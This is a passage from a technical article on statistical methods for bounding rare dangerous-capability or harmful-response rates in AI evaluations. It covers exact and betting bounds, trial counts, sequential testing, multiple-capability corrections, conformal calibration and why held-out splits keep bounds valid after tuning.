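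*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are special cases of this framework. They correspond to games with slightly unfavourable odds, in which the bettor's capital is expected to shrink, so they are wider. In the simulations of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, betting gave clearly the narrowest intervals when the scores had low variance and a lopsided distribution, and intervals about as wide as the others for fair coin tosses. Their method also allows some dependence between graded scores, because it requires only that each score have the expected value $p$ given the earlier ones. For pass-fail results, this condition is equivalent to full independence.

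### The bounds side by side

The table applies each method to three sets of results on 100 tasks, all at one-sided 95% confidence. In the first two sets, each task is a pass or a fail. In the third, the model attempts each task ten times. It solves 30 tasks once each and the other 70 never, so 30 scores are 0.1 and the rest are zero. The average score is 3%, as in the second set. The betting row uses the simplest valid rule, a constant $\lambda=0.75/(1-m)$, so the order of the scores doesn't affect the bound.

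| Method | 0 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 30 scores of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.95% | 7.6% | does not apply |
| Relative entropy (Chernoff) | 2.95% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Betting | 3.9% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8.7% | 16.4% | 12.9% |
| Hoeffding | 12.2% | 15.2% | 15.2% |

For pass-fail results, no other bound beats the exact bound, and any computer can evaluate it, so there is little reason to report anything else. For graded scores, the choice depends on what scores the evaluator expects. The relative-entropy bound is best if the model will probably score zero throughout, and the betting bound is better if small partial scores are likely. The Hoeffding and relative-entropy rows each show the same value for the last two sets because those bounds depend only on the average. The betting and empirical Bernstein bounds also account for how much the scores vary, and thirty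 scores of 0.1 are stronger evidence of a low mean than three scores of 1 because they vary less.

The evaluator has to pick the method, the cap and the staking rule before looking at the scores. The bound in each row of the table is wrong at most 5% of the time, but an evaluator who computes them all and reports the smallest will be wrong whenever any of the bounds is wrong. For $k$ methods, the union bound limits the chance of this only to $5k\%$. Running each method at an error chance of $\delta/k$ keeps the overall chance to at most $\delta$.

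## How many trials does it take to rule a capability out?

For the developer with 100 failures, the number of tasks came first and the bound followed from it. An evaluator who is planning a test works in the other direction and asks how many trials could bring the bound down to a chosen rate $p_0$. If every trial fails, the exact 95% upper bound is at most $p_0$ once $(1-p_0)^n\le 0.05$, so the smallest sufficient number is

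$$n=\left\lceil\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)}\right\rceil.$$

At 95% confidence, excluding a success rate of 5% takes 59 trials with no successes, excluding 1% takes 299, 0.1% takes 2,995 and 0.01% takes 29,956. Raising the confidence level adds comparatively few trials, since excluding 1% at 99% confidence takes 459. All these figures count independent tasks, not repeated attempts at the same task, and don't include tasks used for tuning.

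The threshold should follow from the claim the developer wants to make. Suppose the claim is that an attacker with 100 independent attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.051%, and ruling out a higher rate takes 5,841 trials with no successes. A bound of 1% would allow up to a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

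Such numbers are much harder to reach with long agentic tasks than with short questions. Pilditch (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that a single task in some agentic benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $200 a task, 299 trials cost about $60,000 and 2,995 about $600,000, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

### Allowing for some successes

Requiring 299 trials without a success protects the public well but the developer poorly. A model with a true success rate of 1% passes less than 5% of the time, as intended. But a model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, passes with probability $0.999^{299}$, or 74%. In the other 26% of tests, it succeeds at least once, and the evaluator cannot rule out a rate of 1%.

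A test's power is the probability that it leads to the safe conclusion when the model is below the threshold. The evaluator can raise the power by allowing a few successes and running more trials. If the plan allows $c$ successes, the number of trials $n$ must be large enough that a model with a 1% success rate has $c$ or fewer successes at most 5% of the time. The table shows the smallest such $n$ and the chance of passing at three true success rates.

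| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Passes at 0.1% | Passes at 0.2% | Passes at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 93% | 46% |

Allowing two successes is reasonable if the evaluator expects a success rate near 0.1%. None of these plans is likely to rule out the capability for a model with a rate of 0.5%, which is below the threshold but too close to it for a few hundred trials to distinguish them.

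In work listed in the programme of ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves of this kind for the hypothesis that $p$ is below $p_0$. They apply them to published evaluations and find that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. With fewer than 299 trials, for example, a test has no power to exclude 1% at 95% confidence, because the upper bound stays above 1% even if the model fails every trial. An underpowered negative result means that the test could not have supported the claim, not that the model is dangerous.

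A test set large enough to bound one model's rate can still be "underpowered" for detecting a difference between two models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the laboratory of the security company APIsec, distinguishes these two tasks. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to exclude a rate of 1% if the model never complies. But it has only 22.6% power to detect that a new model has halved an old model's 1% rate, and reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. A developer therefore needs far more data to claim an improvement than to claim that a model's rate is below a limit.

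### Why checking repeatedly breaks the bound

Suppose the evaluator plans 299 trials, sees one success, and continues to 473 because one success in 473 trials also gives an exact bound below 1%. The combined procedure has an error chance above 5%. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 4.95% chance of passing the first stage with no successes. It also has a 15.0% chance of exactly one success in the first 299 trials, followed by a 17.4% chance of 174 straight failures, which adds another 2.6% for a total of 7.6%.

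If the evaluator is willing to extend testing to 628 trials after a second success, the chance of error rises to 9.3%. It rises to 10.7% if they would also continue to 773 trials after a third success, and to 11.8% if they would continue to 913 after a fourth. An evaluator who calculates the exact bound after every trial and stops once it is at most 1% is following the same procedure, even without a written plan. With no limit on the number of trials, a model with a true success rate of exactly 1% would be certain to pass eventually.

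The 5% chance of error assumes one look at the data. Each additional look is another chance to see an unrepresentative run of failures, and stopping after such a run prevents later trials from correcting it. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) says that an ordinary confidence interval's guarantee therefore holds only when the number of queries is fixed in advance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, adds that naive repeated testing has no fixed false-positive rate, because the inflation depends on the number and spacing of the looks.

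Stopping based on the observed rate itself is much worse. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (Chang, 2026) simulates a rule that declares the event rate to be below 0.5% as soon as the running average is that low, after at least 30 trials. When the true rate was 1%, the rule made this false declaration in 80.8% of 1,000 runs. Most of these errors happen at the first check, because 74% of runs at that rate have no events in their first 30 trials.

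### A test that permits continuous checking

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, solves the problem by keeping a running score of the evidence. The evaluator chooses the rate to exclude, $p_0$, and a lower rate $p_1$ that the model might plausibly have. After $n$ trials with $x$ successes, the score is the likelihood ratio

$$M_n=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-x},$$

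which says how many times more probable the results are at $p_1$ than at $p_0$. It starts at 1, and each failure raises it while each success lowers it.

If the true rate is $p_0$, the next trial multiplies the score by a factor whose expected value is

$$p_0\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_0)\cdot\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}=1.$$

At any higher true rate, successes are more common, so the expected factor is below 1. For a model at or above the threshold, the score is therefore not expected to grow on the next trial, whatever the earlier results. This makes the score a non-negative supermartingale.

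Ville's inequality turns this into an error guarantee. Imagine that the evaluator stops the first time the score reaches 20, or after some very large number of trials if it never does. Since no trial has an expected factor above 1, the expected score at stopping is at most 1, and by Markov's inequality the score has reached 20 with probability at most 1/20. The limit on the number of trials can be as large as we like, and hence

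$$\Pr(M_n\ge 20\text{ for some }n)\le 0.05.$$

The evaluator may check the score after every trial and declare the rate below $p_0$ the first time the score reaches 20. For an error chance $\delta$ other than 5%, the threshold is $1/\delta$.

With $p_0=1\%$ and $p_1=0.1\%$, each failure multiplies the score by $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.0091, and each success divides it by 10. If there are no successes, the score after $n$ trials is $(0.999/0.99)^n$, which reaches 20 after 332 trials, 33 more than the fixed plan. Each success takes about 254 further failures to offset, so the test ends after 587 trials with one success and 842 with two.

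Whether the sequential test saves trials depends on the fixed plan it replaces. It saves none compared with the plan for 299 clean trials. But if the evaluator caps the test at 842 trials and makes no claim when the score hasn't reached 20 by then, a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes 96% of the time and needs 429 trials on average. The fixed plan with nearly the same power, 97%, always takes 628 trials. If the model cannot do the tasks at all, the sequential test ends after 332. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

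Wald's test also has a lower line, at which the evaluator gives up on excluding $p_0$. Giving up early cannot make a false claim of safety more likely, so the test stays valid, but it loses some power. Chang states the standard pair of lines. For 5% errors of both kinds, the upper line is at 19, which a clean run reaches after 326 trials. These lines are approximations, and a line at 19 guarantees only that the chance of a false safety claim is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. A line at 20 guarantees 5%, which is worth the six extra trials for a safety claim.

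The choice of $p_1$ affects the length of the test but not its validity. With $p_1=0.1\%$, the score tends to fall whenever the true rate is above about 0.39%, so a model at 0.5% passes only about half the time, however long the evaluator continues. Setting $p_1$ at 0.5% would fix that, but it would raise the number of clean trials needed from 332 to 595. Chang's simulations also use a cautious $p_1$, set at half the threshold. The sequential test made no false declarations in the case where the running-average rule had a false-declaration rate of 80.8%. But it was slow, needing an average of 1,627 trials to show that a model with a true rate of 0.1% was below 0.5%.

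Most evaluators don't need to check the results after every trial, and checking on a fixed schedule takes fewer trials. For example, the evaluator could stop at 330 trials if there has been no success, and otherwise continue to 547 and allow one success in total. A model with a true success rate of 1% passes at the first check 3.63% of the time and at the second 1.37%, for a total just under 5%. This plan needs fewer trials than the continuous test at both points and has 91% power at a true rate of 0.1%, but it doesn't allow the evaluator to continue past 547. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes such group-sequential designs as a middle ground. In its simulation of a school trial with 200 pupils in each group, continuously monitored tests detected the effect in 17% to 21% of runs, compared with 52% for a test planned at that size.

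### Bounds that hold at every moment

The evaluator may want a number to report whenever testing ends, in addition to a verdict on one threshold. A confidence sequence provides it. This is a series of upper bounds $U_1,U_2,\dots$ for which

$$\Pr(p\le U_n\text{ for every }n)\ge 1-\delta,$$

so the bound is trustworthy at any stopping point. Hsu and Shekhar construct confidence sequences by running one test against every candidate rate and keeping the candidates whose scores have stayed below $1/\delta$.

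The betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas already has this form. If the stakes do not depend on the planned number of trials, Ville's inequality applies to the bettor's capital at every step. With a constant stake, the betting bound of 3.9% for 0 successes in 100 trials is therefore valid regardless of why the evaluator stopped at 100, while the exact bound of 2.95% is valid only if the evaluator had planned to run 100 trials.

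Several recent methods combine such monitoring with a choice of which tasks to run next. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups similar questions and runs its trials on the groups with the most uncertainty. It matched the accuracy of full evaluations of GPT-4o on three benchmarks with 20% to 40% fewer questions. However, its proof covers a fixed grouping, while the practical algorithm keeps regrouping the questions as results come in. *CELEUS* (2026) tested the consequence on synthetic data and found that Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS's own intervals, which use a running score like Wald's.

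On three large benchmarks, *CELEUS* also needed 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than a standard sequential method, helped by a smaller model that predicts the results. These savings don't carry over to small sets of dangerous tasks, because the method adds a margin for generalizing from the pool of tasks to the population behind it, and that margin grows as the pool shrinks. It is about half a percentage point for the benchmarks, which have 68,000 to 128,000 questions, but would be 14.8 points for a pool of 100 tasks, even if the evaluator ran them all. Adaptive selection may not help much anyway. Hsu and Shekhar found that picking questions uniformly at random sometimes beat their adaptive rules, and such rules have little variation to exploit when a model fails almost every task.

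AISI's open-source tool *optstop*, which Pilditch describes, instead stops testing when a Bayesian credible interval is narrow enough or when further trials have ceased to narrow it. In nine test settings, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials with little change in the scores. Because a run of failures narrows the interval before a rare success appears, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. A target width of 5 percentage points then effectively becomes 1 point. None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

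Pilditch defends stopping at will on the Bayesian grounds that the updated distribution depends only on the prior and the likelihood, not on the reason for stopping. This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee the interval's error rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true value about 80% of the time, and Pilditch states clearly that the tool guarantees width, not coverage. The tool is therefore useful for deciding where to spend a testing budget, but an upper limit taken from it would be a weak basis for a safety claim.

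### Several capabilities at once

Evaluators usually test for more than one capability. Suppose a model has a true rate of exactly 1% on each of ten capabilities, and the evaluator runs 299 independent trials for each. Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out its capability, so the chance of wrongly ruling out at least one of the ten is about 40%.

Bonferroni's correction applies the union bound, dividing the allowed error by the number of capabilities $m$. With ten capabilities, each test is allowed a 0.5% chance of error, and ruling out a 1% success rate takes 528 clean trials per capability instead of 299. The number of trials needed grows only logarithmically with $m$. If the evaluator keeps to 299 trials per capability and all are clean, they can be 95% confident that all ten success rates are below 1.76%.

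Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a less strict correction based on Simes's test. It sorts the $m$ p-values (for a clean run, the p-value is $(1-p_0)^n$) and compares the $k$-th smallest with $k\delta/m$. If any p-value is small enough, the test rejects the hypothesis that all $m$ capabilities reach their thresholds. This shows only that at least one does not, and identifying which ones takes further steps. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) defends Bonferroni's correction but acknowledges that it is not the most powerful method. It gives simultaneous intervals for every quantity measured and works with sequential monitoring, where the methods of Holm and Hommel do not match it. In the sequential test against 1%, the evaluator raises the rejection threshold from 20 to 200, which a clean run reaches after 586 trials.

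A developer needs no correction for multiple tests under the common rule of releasing the model only when all ten tests exclude their thresholds. A wrongful release would require a false result on a capability that does reach its threshold, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other tests there are. However, this rule can have low power. A model with a true rate of 0.1% on every capability would pass all ten clean-run tests only 5% of the time. With 773 trials and three successes allowed on each test, it would pass all ten 92% of the time.

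### Very rare successes

At low enough rates, no practical number of trials gives much information. Kaur measures the information in a result by how much it changes the odds between two hypotheses, such as a harmful-response rate of $p$ and one of $p/2$. At $p=1\%$, a clean result on 520 prompts (no harmful responses) divides the odds of the higher rate by nearly 14, which is 3.8 bits of evidence (one bit is a factor of two). At 0.1%, it divides them by only 1.3, or 0.375 bits, so someone who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a 44% chance. At 0.01%, the result provides 0.038 bits and barely changes the odds.

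At the 0.1% level, a single harmful response among the 520 prompts provides 0.625 bits of evidence, more than the clean result does. At 1%, the clean result is stronger evidence. The evidence is weak at low rates partly because the test compares a rate with half that rate, and the two are hard to tell apart. Testing 0.1% against a rate of zero would double the evidence from a clean run to 0.75 bits, which is still little, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% produces no harmful response to 520 prompts 59% of the time.

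The upper bound remains valid throughout. Zero harmful responses in 520 independent prompts give an exact 95% upper bound of 0.57%, about one in 174, and Kaur recommends reporting that figure instead of just stating that no harm occurred. The bits of evidence, by contrast, compare two chosen rates and do not bound the true rate.

Kaur also works out how the stakes affect the number of trials needed. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a clean result that divides the odds by 100. That takes 915 prompts at a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. With a ceiling of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence.

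One alternative is a red-team campaign that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. If a campaign would elicit the harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, as much as about 4,400 prompts at the 0.1% level. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and estimating the 90% figure requires a reference model known to have the capability. If an expert makes 100 attempts, each informed by the last, they count as one trial. The result can change a judgement about whether the model is dangerous, but it doesn't provide an upper bound on the capability rate.

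Evaluators can also search for rare outputs instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* does this for a single fixed prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate exactly how likely a given answer is. The algorithm searches the tree of possible answers, favouring branches that look likely to turn harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Any harmful answers it misses would only increase the total, so the sum is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, with no sampling error, given the rule for what counts as harmful. The bound is still valid if the search is poor, but it is less useful.

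With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the search usually found a lower bound above zero in cases where ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. The largest was about 1.3 in a million, which matters if people send the prompt millions of times. A lower bound can support only a claim of danger, because the unexplored branches may contain much more harm. The paper still uses sampling and the Clopper-Pearson method for upper bounds, which ranged from about 4% to 28% on the same budget. Each bound applies to a single prompt, and extending the search to a population of prompts is future work.

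## Why does a held-out split keep the bound valid after tuning?

The calculations so far took the configuration as given. Developers usually reach it by trial and error, and the scores from this search predict later performance poorly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI-written clinical notes, describes prompt searches that gained five to seven percentage points on the 20 consultations used to accept or reject prompts. The gains did not appear on 47 held-out consultations.

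In the earlier example, a developer tunes on 60 of 160 independently drawn tasks, freezes the configuration and runs it on the other 100. If the model fails all 100, the 95% upper bound is 2.95%, the same as if the developer had fixed the configuration from the start.

### The conditioning argument

$T$ denotes the tuning set together with any random choices made during the search, $c(T)$ denotes the configuration the search selects, and $p_{c(T)}$ denotes the capability rate under that configuration.

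1. Fix $T$. The search is over, so $c(T)$ is one particular configuration with one particular rate. Nobody knows the rate, but it no longer changes.
2. The developer drew the held-out tasks independently of $T$, so knowing $T$ gives no information about them. Given $T$, they are still 100 independent draws from the population, and the number of successes $X$ is binomial with rate $p_{c(T)}$.
3. The Clopper-Pearson bound has coverage of at least $1-\delta$ at every rate, including this one. Hence $\Pr(p_{c(T)}\le U(X)\mid T)\ge 1-\delta$.
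4. Step 3 holds for every tuning set the developer might have drawn, so it also holds on average:

$$\Pr\bigl(p_{c(T)}\le U(X)\bigr)=\mathbb E_T\bigl[\Pr\bigl(p_{c(T)}\le U(X)\mid T\bigr)\bigr]\ge 1-\delta.$$

For example, suppose half of all possible tuning sets lead to a configuration with a rate of 1%, and the other half to one with a rate of 3%. With 100 held-out tasks, the exact bound's coverage is 100% at the first rate and 95.2% at the second. Overall coverage is the average of the two, 97.6%, and it cannot fall below 95% when coverage at each rate is at least 95%.

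The bound's validity does not depend on how many prompts the developer tried, whether another model wrote them, or why the developer kept the winner. The only requirement, which Langford states for classifiers, is that whoever chooses the classifier must commit to it without knowledge of the test examples. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, likewise trace the validity of a holdout estimate to the predictor's independence from the holdout data. For automated prompt search, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPLICE* that the winning prompt's validation score is biased upward because it is the highest of many, while its score on the reserved test set is free of that bias.

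*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) uses the conditioning argument to certify guardrails, which are language models prompted to block malicious inputs. In one procedure, an optimizer writes 20 prompts from training data, and Clopper-Pearson bounds on separate data then determine which prompts miss few enough attacks. The proof treats the training data as fixed, and the bounds hold whatever those data were. The procedure certified a prompt in 8 of 12 prompt-injection settings, and in all eight the missed-attack rate on a third, untouched set was within the target. Because all 20 prompts are tested on the same certification data, Jawad and colleagues divide the allowed error probability by 20. A developer who tests only one frozen configuration on the held-out tasks needs no such correction, however long the search was.

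But the bound applies only to $c(T)$, so a developer who hardly searched gets a valid bound on the rate of a poorly elicited model.

### One future trial

Step 2 needs independence. With only exchangeability, a weaker guarantee is still available. Suppose that, given the tuning set, the $n$ held-out trials and one future trial under the same configuration are exchangeable, so that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Then

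$$\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ held-out trials fail and the future trial succeeds})\le\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

To prove it, let $A_i$ be the event that trial $i$ is the only success among the $n+1$ trials. The event in the formula is $A_{n+1}$. The trials are exchangeable, and swapping trials $i$ and $j$ turns $A_i$ into $A_j$, so $A_1,\dots,A_{n+1}$ all have the same probability. No two can occur together, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and each is at most $1/(n+1)$.

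For 100 held-out tasks, the probability of 100 failures followed by a success on the next trial is at most 1/101, or 0.99%. This limit can't be lowered if we assume only that the trials are exchangeable, because the probability is exactly 1/101 when exactly one of the 101 trials succeeds and is equally likely to be in any position. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the probability is $(1-p)^np$ with $n = 100$, which is at most 0.37%.

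The 1% limit applies to the probability that a model fails 100 trials and then succeeds on the next, not to its chance of success once it has failed all 100. A model with a true success rate of 5% will fail 100 independent tasks and then solve the next only 0.03% of the time, because 100 straight failures are so rare at that rate. If it does fail all 100, its chance of solving the next task is still 5%.

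It also covers just one future trial. For $m$ future trials, the chance of a clean test followed by at least one success is at most $m/(n+m)$. This is because a randomly chosen success is equally likely, by exchangeability, to be in any of the $n+m$ positions, and a clean test requires it to be among the last $m$. If an attacker makes 100 attempts after a test of 100 tasks, the limit is 50%. A bound on the success rate does not depend on the number of future trials.

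Exchangeability can also fail between the test trials and the later trials that the bound is meant to cover. In the earlier example of a server that is down on half of all days, trials on the test day are exchangeable with one another but not with a trial on another day. If the days are independent and the model succeeds on every trial when the server is up, there is a 25% chance that the test records no successes and a trial on a given later day succeeds.

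### Conformal calibration

The same counting argument works for any numerical score, and in its general form it is called conformal prediction. The evaluator uses the tuning data to fix a rule that gives each trial a score $s$. If the $n$ held-out scores and a future score are exchangeable, the future score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$, apart from ties. Let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest held-out score, with $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. Then

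$$\Pr(s_{n+1}\le\hat q)\ge1-\alpha.$$

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a standard proof. When $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, the threshold is infinite, so the guarantee is uninformative. When $\alpha$ equals $1/(n+1)$, the threshold is the largest held-out score. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, this second case is the guarantee just proved for one future trial.

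The probability $1-\alpha$ is an average over possible held-out sets, but an evaluator draws only one and may use its threshold for thousands of future trials. The share of future scores above the threshold depends on the set drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, for scores without ties, the share at or below the threshold follows a Beta distribution. If the threshold is the largest of 100 independent scores, the share above it averages 0.99% and is at most 2.95% with probability 95%.

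This is the same exact bound as for 100 trials with no errors. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) compares the conformal formula with Langford's hold-out bound. Both invert the same binomial distribution, but the hold-out bound uses the observed number of errors, while the conformal formula uses roughly the expected number, which the evaluator sets in advance. Vovk adds that several researchers have found the hold-out estimate "surprisingly difficult to beat".

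The Beta distribution does not strictly require independence either. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives it from exchangeability for the long-run share in an endless series of future trials. In the server example, that series consists of trials on the day of the test, so the bound covers that day's rate and not the average over days.

#### Calibrating the time to a first unsafe response

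Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, apply conformal calibration to repeated sampling. For each prompt, they want a number of generations before which an unsafe response is unlikely. A regression model trained on separate prompts predicts a candidate for each level $\tau$, chosen so that the first unsafe response should come earlier with probability $\tau$.

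These predictions may be very inaccurate, so the method uses held-out prompts to calibrate the level $\tau$. For each $\tau$, it estimates how often the first unsafe response comes earlier than predicted. It then uses the largest $\tau$ for which this estimate, and the estimate at every smaller level, is at most $\alpha$.

Unsafe responses are often so rare that sampling until one appears would take too many generations. The method therefore selects each calibration prompt with some probability $\pi_i$ and skips the rest. It samples each selected prompt up to its predicted number of generations, subject to a cap, and counts that prompt $1/\pi_i$ times to make up for similar prompts it skipped. The evaluator has to set these probabilities before sampling begins, because drawing more samples from prompts that start to look risky would invalidate the calibration.

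The guarantee has two layers. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, the first unsafe response to a new prompt comes no earlier than predicted with probability at least

$$1-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\ln\frac1\delta},$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration prompts and $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the weights $1/\pi_i$. The prompts must be independent draws from one distribution, but the responses to a single prompt may depend on each other in any way. This allows for an attacker who revises an attack after each refusal.

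Davidov and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, with 99,442 sentence openings and about 30 million responses labelled by a toxicity classifier. The target was 90% coverage, and the calibrated predictions came close to it at every sampling budget, with little variation between runs. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious in this experiment and fell short of the target in another on synthetic data. A simpler way of allocating the samples gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

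The formal guarantee is looser than these results. With the experiment's roughly 19,900 calibration prompts and $\delta=5\%$, the square-root term is at least 3.2 percentage points. With 100 calibration tasks it would be at least 46 points, so the guarantee for a 90% coverage target would be at most 44%. The method therefore suits prompts that can be run in the thousands better than a small set of agentic tasks. Its coverage is also an average over prompts, and Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold within a group selected for especially low or high predictions.

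### What the split costs

Tasks used for tuning no longer count towards the bound. If the developer has only 100 tasks and holds out 25, a clean run on those 25 gives an upper bound of $1-0.05^{1/25}=11.3\%$, nearly four times the 2.95% that 100 held-out tasks would give.

| Held out | Left for tuning | 95% bound, no successes | 95% bound, one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 11.3% | 17.6% |
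| 50 | 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 75 | 25 | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| 90 | 10 | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 0 | 2.95% | 4.7% |

The benefit of adding held-out tasks shrinks quickly. Going from 25 to 50 lowers the clean-run bound by 5.5 points, while going from 75 to 100 lowers it by only 1.

A smaller tuning set makes it harder to identify the better configuration. Suppose two configurations have true rates of 10% and 20%, and their results are independent. The better one scores strictly higher about 95% of the time on 75 tuning tasks, but only about 79% of the time on 25.

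It is sensible to choose the split sizes based on the threshold in the safety claim. Excluding a rate of 5% takes 59 clean trials, which leaves 41 of the 100 tasks for tuning. Excluding 1% takes 299, so no split of 100 tasks would be enough. The developer should fix the sizes and assign the tasks at random before running anything, since trying several splits and reporting the best one would void the guarantee.

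Step 2 of the conditioning argument requires the held-out tasks to be draws from the population, but the tuning tasks only have to carry no information about the held-out ones. The developer can therefore tune on public tasks, or on easier ones, and save every task from the population for the final test. Easier tasks may be better for tuning, because if the model fails every hard task, the developer can't tell which prompt works best. A configuration tuned on easy tasks may fit hard ones poorly, but the bound would still be valid for that configuration.

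An evaluator can also avoid splitting the data. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses the full sample both to fine-tune a judge and to certify it, so its bound includes a penalty that grows with the length of the judge's description. Langford's "Occam's Razor bound" shows how such a penalty compares with the loss of precision from a split. Before seeing any data, the evaluator gives each possible configuration $c$ a share $P(c)$ of the allowed error chance $\delta$, with shares summing to at most 1. The exact bound at error chance $\delta P(c)$ is then valid for whichever configuration the evaluator picks.

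Using the full sample can be the better choice for a short list of candidates, but an open-ended search needs a split. With 20 configurations listed in advance and equal shares, a clean run on all 100 tasks gives a bound of 5.8%, the same as a clean run on 50 held-out tasks. With 8,000 configurations, the bound is 11.3%, the same as for a clean run on 25 held-out tasks. If the search is over free text and the chosen prompt takes 1,000 bits to write down, its share is about $2^{-1000}$ and the bound is 99.9%.

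### Why cross-validation results cannot be pooled

Cross-validation yields a test result for every task, but it does not justify reporting a bound of 2.95% when all 100 results are failures. In this procedure, the developer divides the 100 tasks into four folds of 25, tunes on three folds, tests on the fourth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once.

The 100 results come from up to four different configurations, with 25 tasks in each fold. Each fold alone supports a bound of 11.3% for the configuration tested on it. The results also can't be pooled as if they were independent, because the tasks in each fold help choose the configurations tested on the other folds.

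An artificial example shows how badly a bound pooled across cross-validation folds can fail. Half the tasks in a population involve Linux machines and half involve Windows machines. Configuration A solves every Linux task and no Windows task, and configuration B does the reverse, so each has a true rate of 50%. The developer follows an arbitrary rule of using A if the tuning set has an odd number of Linux tasks and B if it has an even number. The developer then runs cross-validation on 100 tasks, with one task per fold. Suppose the 100 tasks include an odd number of Linux tasks. Leaving out a Linux task makes the remaining number even, so the rule picks B, which fails on Linux. Leaving out a Windows task keeps the number odd, so the rule picks A, which fails on Windows. The chosen configuration therefore fails all 100 held-out tasks. This happens half the time, and the pooled upper bound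 is then 2.95% even though the true rate is 50%.

This tuning rule is unrealistic, but a simple split keeps the bound valid even here, since the held-out results are independent trials at a rate of 50%. With cross-validation, whether the bound is valid depends on how the search behaves, and Langford notes that only weak general results are known for some variants of the method.

The problem also appears with ordinary methods. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a standard regression classifier with 90 observations and 1,000 candidate predictors. Intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to be correct. The usual formula underestimates the variance because it leaves out the correlation between folds. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator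 of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased under all distributions. Bates and colleagues propose a nested form of cross-validation whose intervals had approximately correct coverage in many of their examples, but this is not a finite-sample guarantee.

Cross-validation may also estimate a different quantity. For ordinary linear regression, Bates and colleagues prove that it estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets more accurately than it estimates the error of the model at hand. In a capability test, the corresponding quantity is the average rate over all the configurations the same search might have produced. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that this kind of average is the right target for comparing tuned systems. Their method freezes a shortlist of configurations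 and averages over repeated splits of a separate set of tasks, and its intervals are valid only asymptotically.

The average success rate across searches can mislead in a safety claim. If one search in ten finds a configuration with a 30% success rate and the others find nothing, the average is 3%. A developer who holds the successful configuration needs to know that its success rate is 30%.

### Random draws from a fixed pool

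If someone wrote the pool of tasks rather than sampling it from a population, the evaluator can still get a valid bound by choosing the held-out tasks at random, but the bound applies only to that pool.

Suppose the pool has 260 tasks and the developer tunes on 60, leaving $R=200$. If the budget allows only 100 runs, the evaluator can draw 100 of the 200 at random. Let $M$ be the number of the 200 that the frozen configuration would solve. Given the tuning set, $M$ is fixed, and the number of successes among $n$ tasks drawn without replacement follows the hypergeometric distribution:

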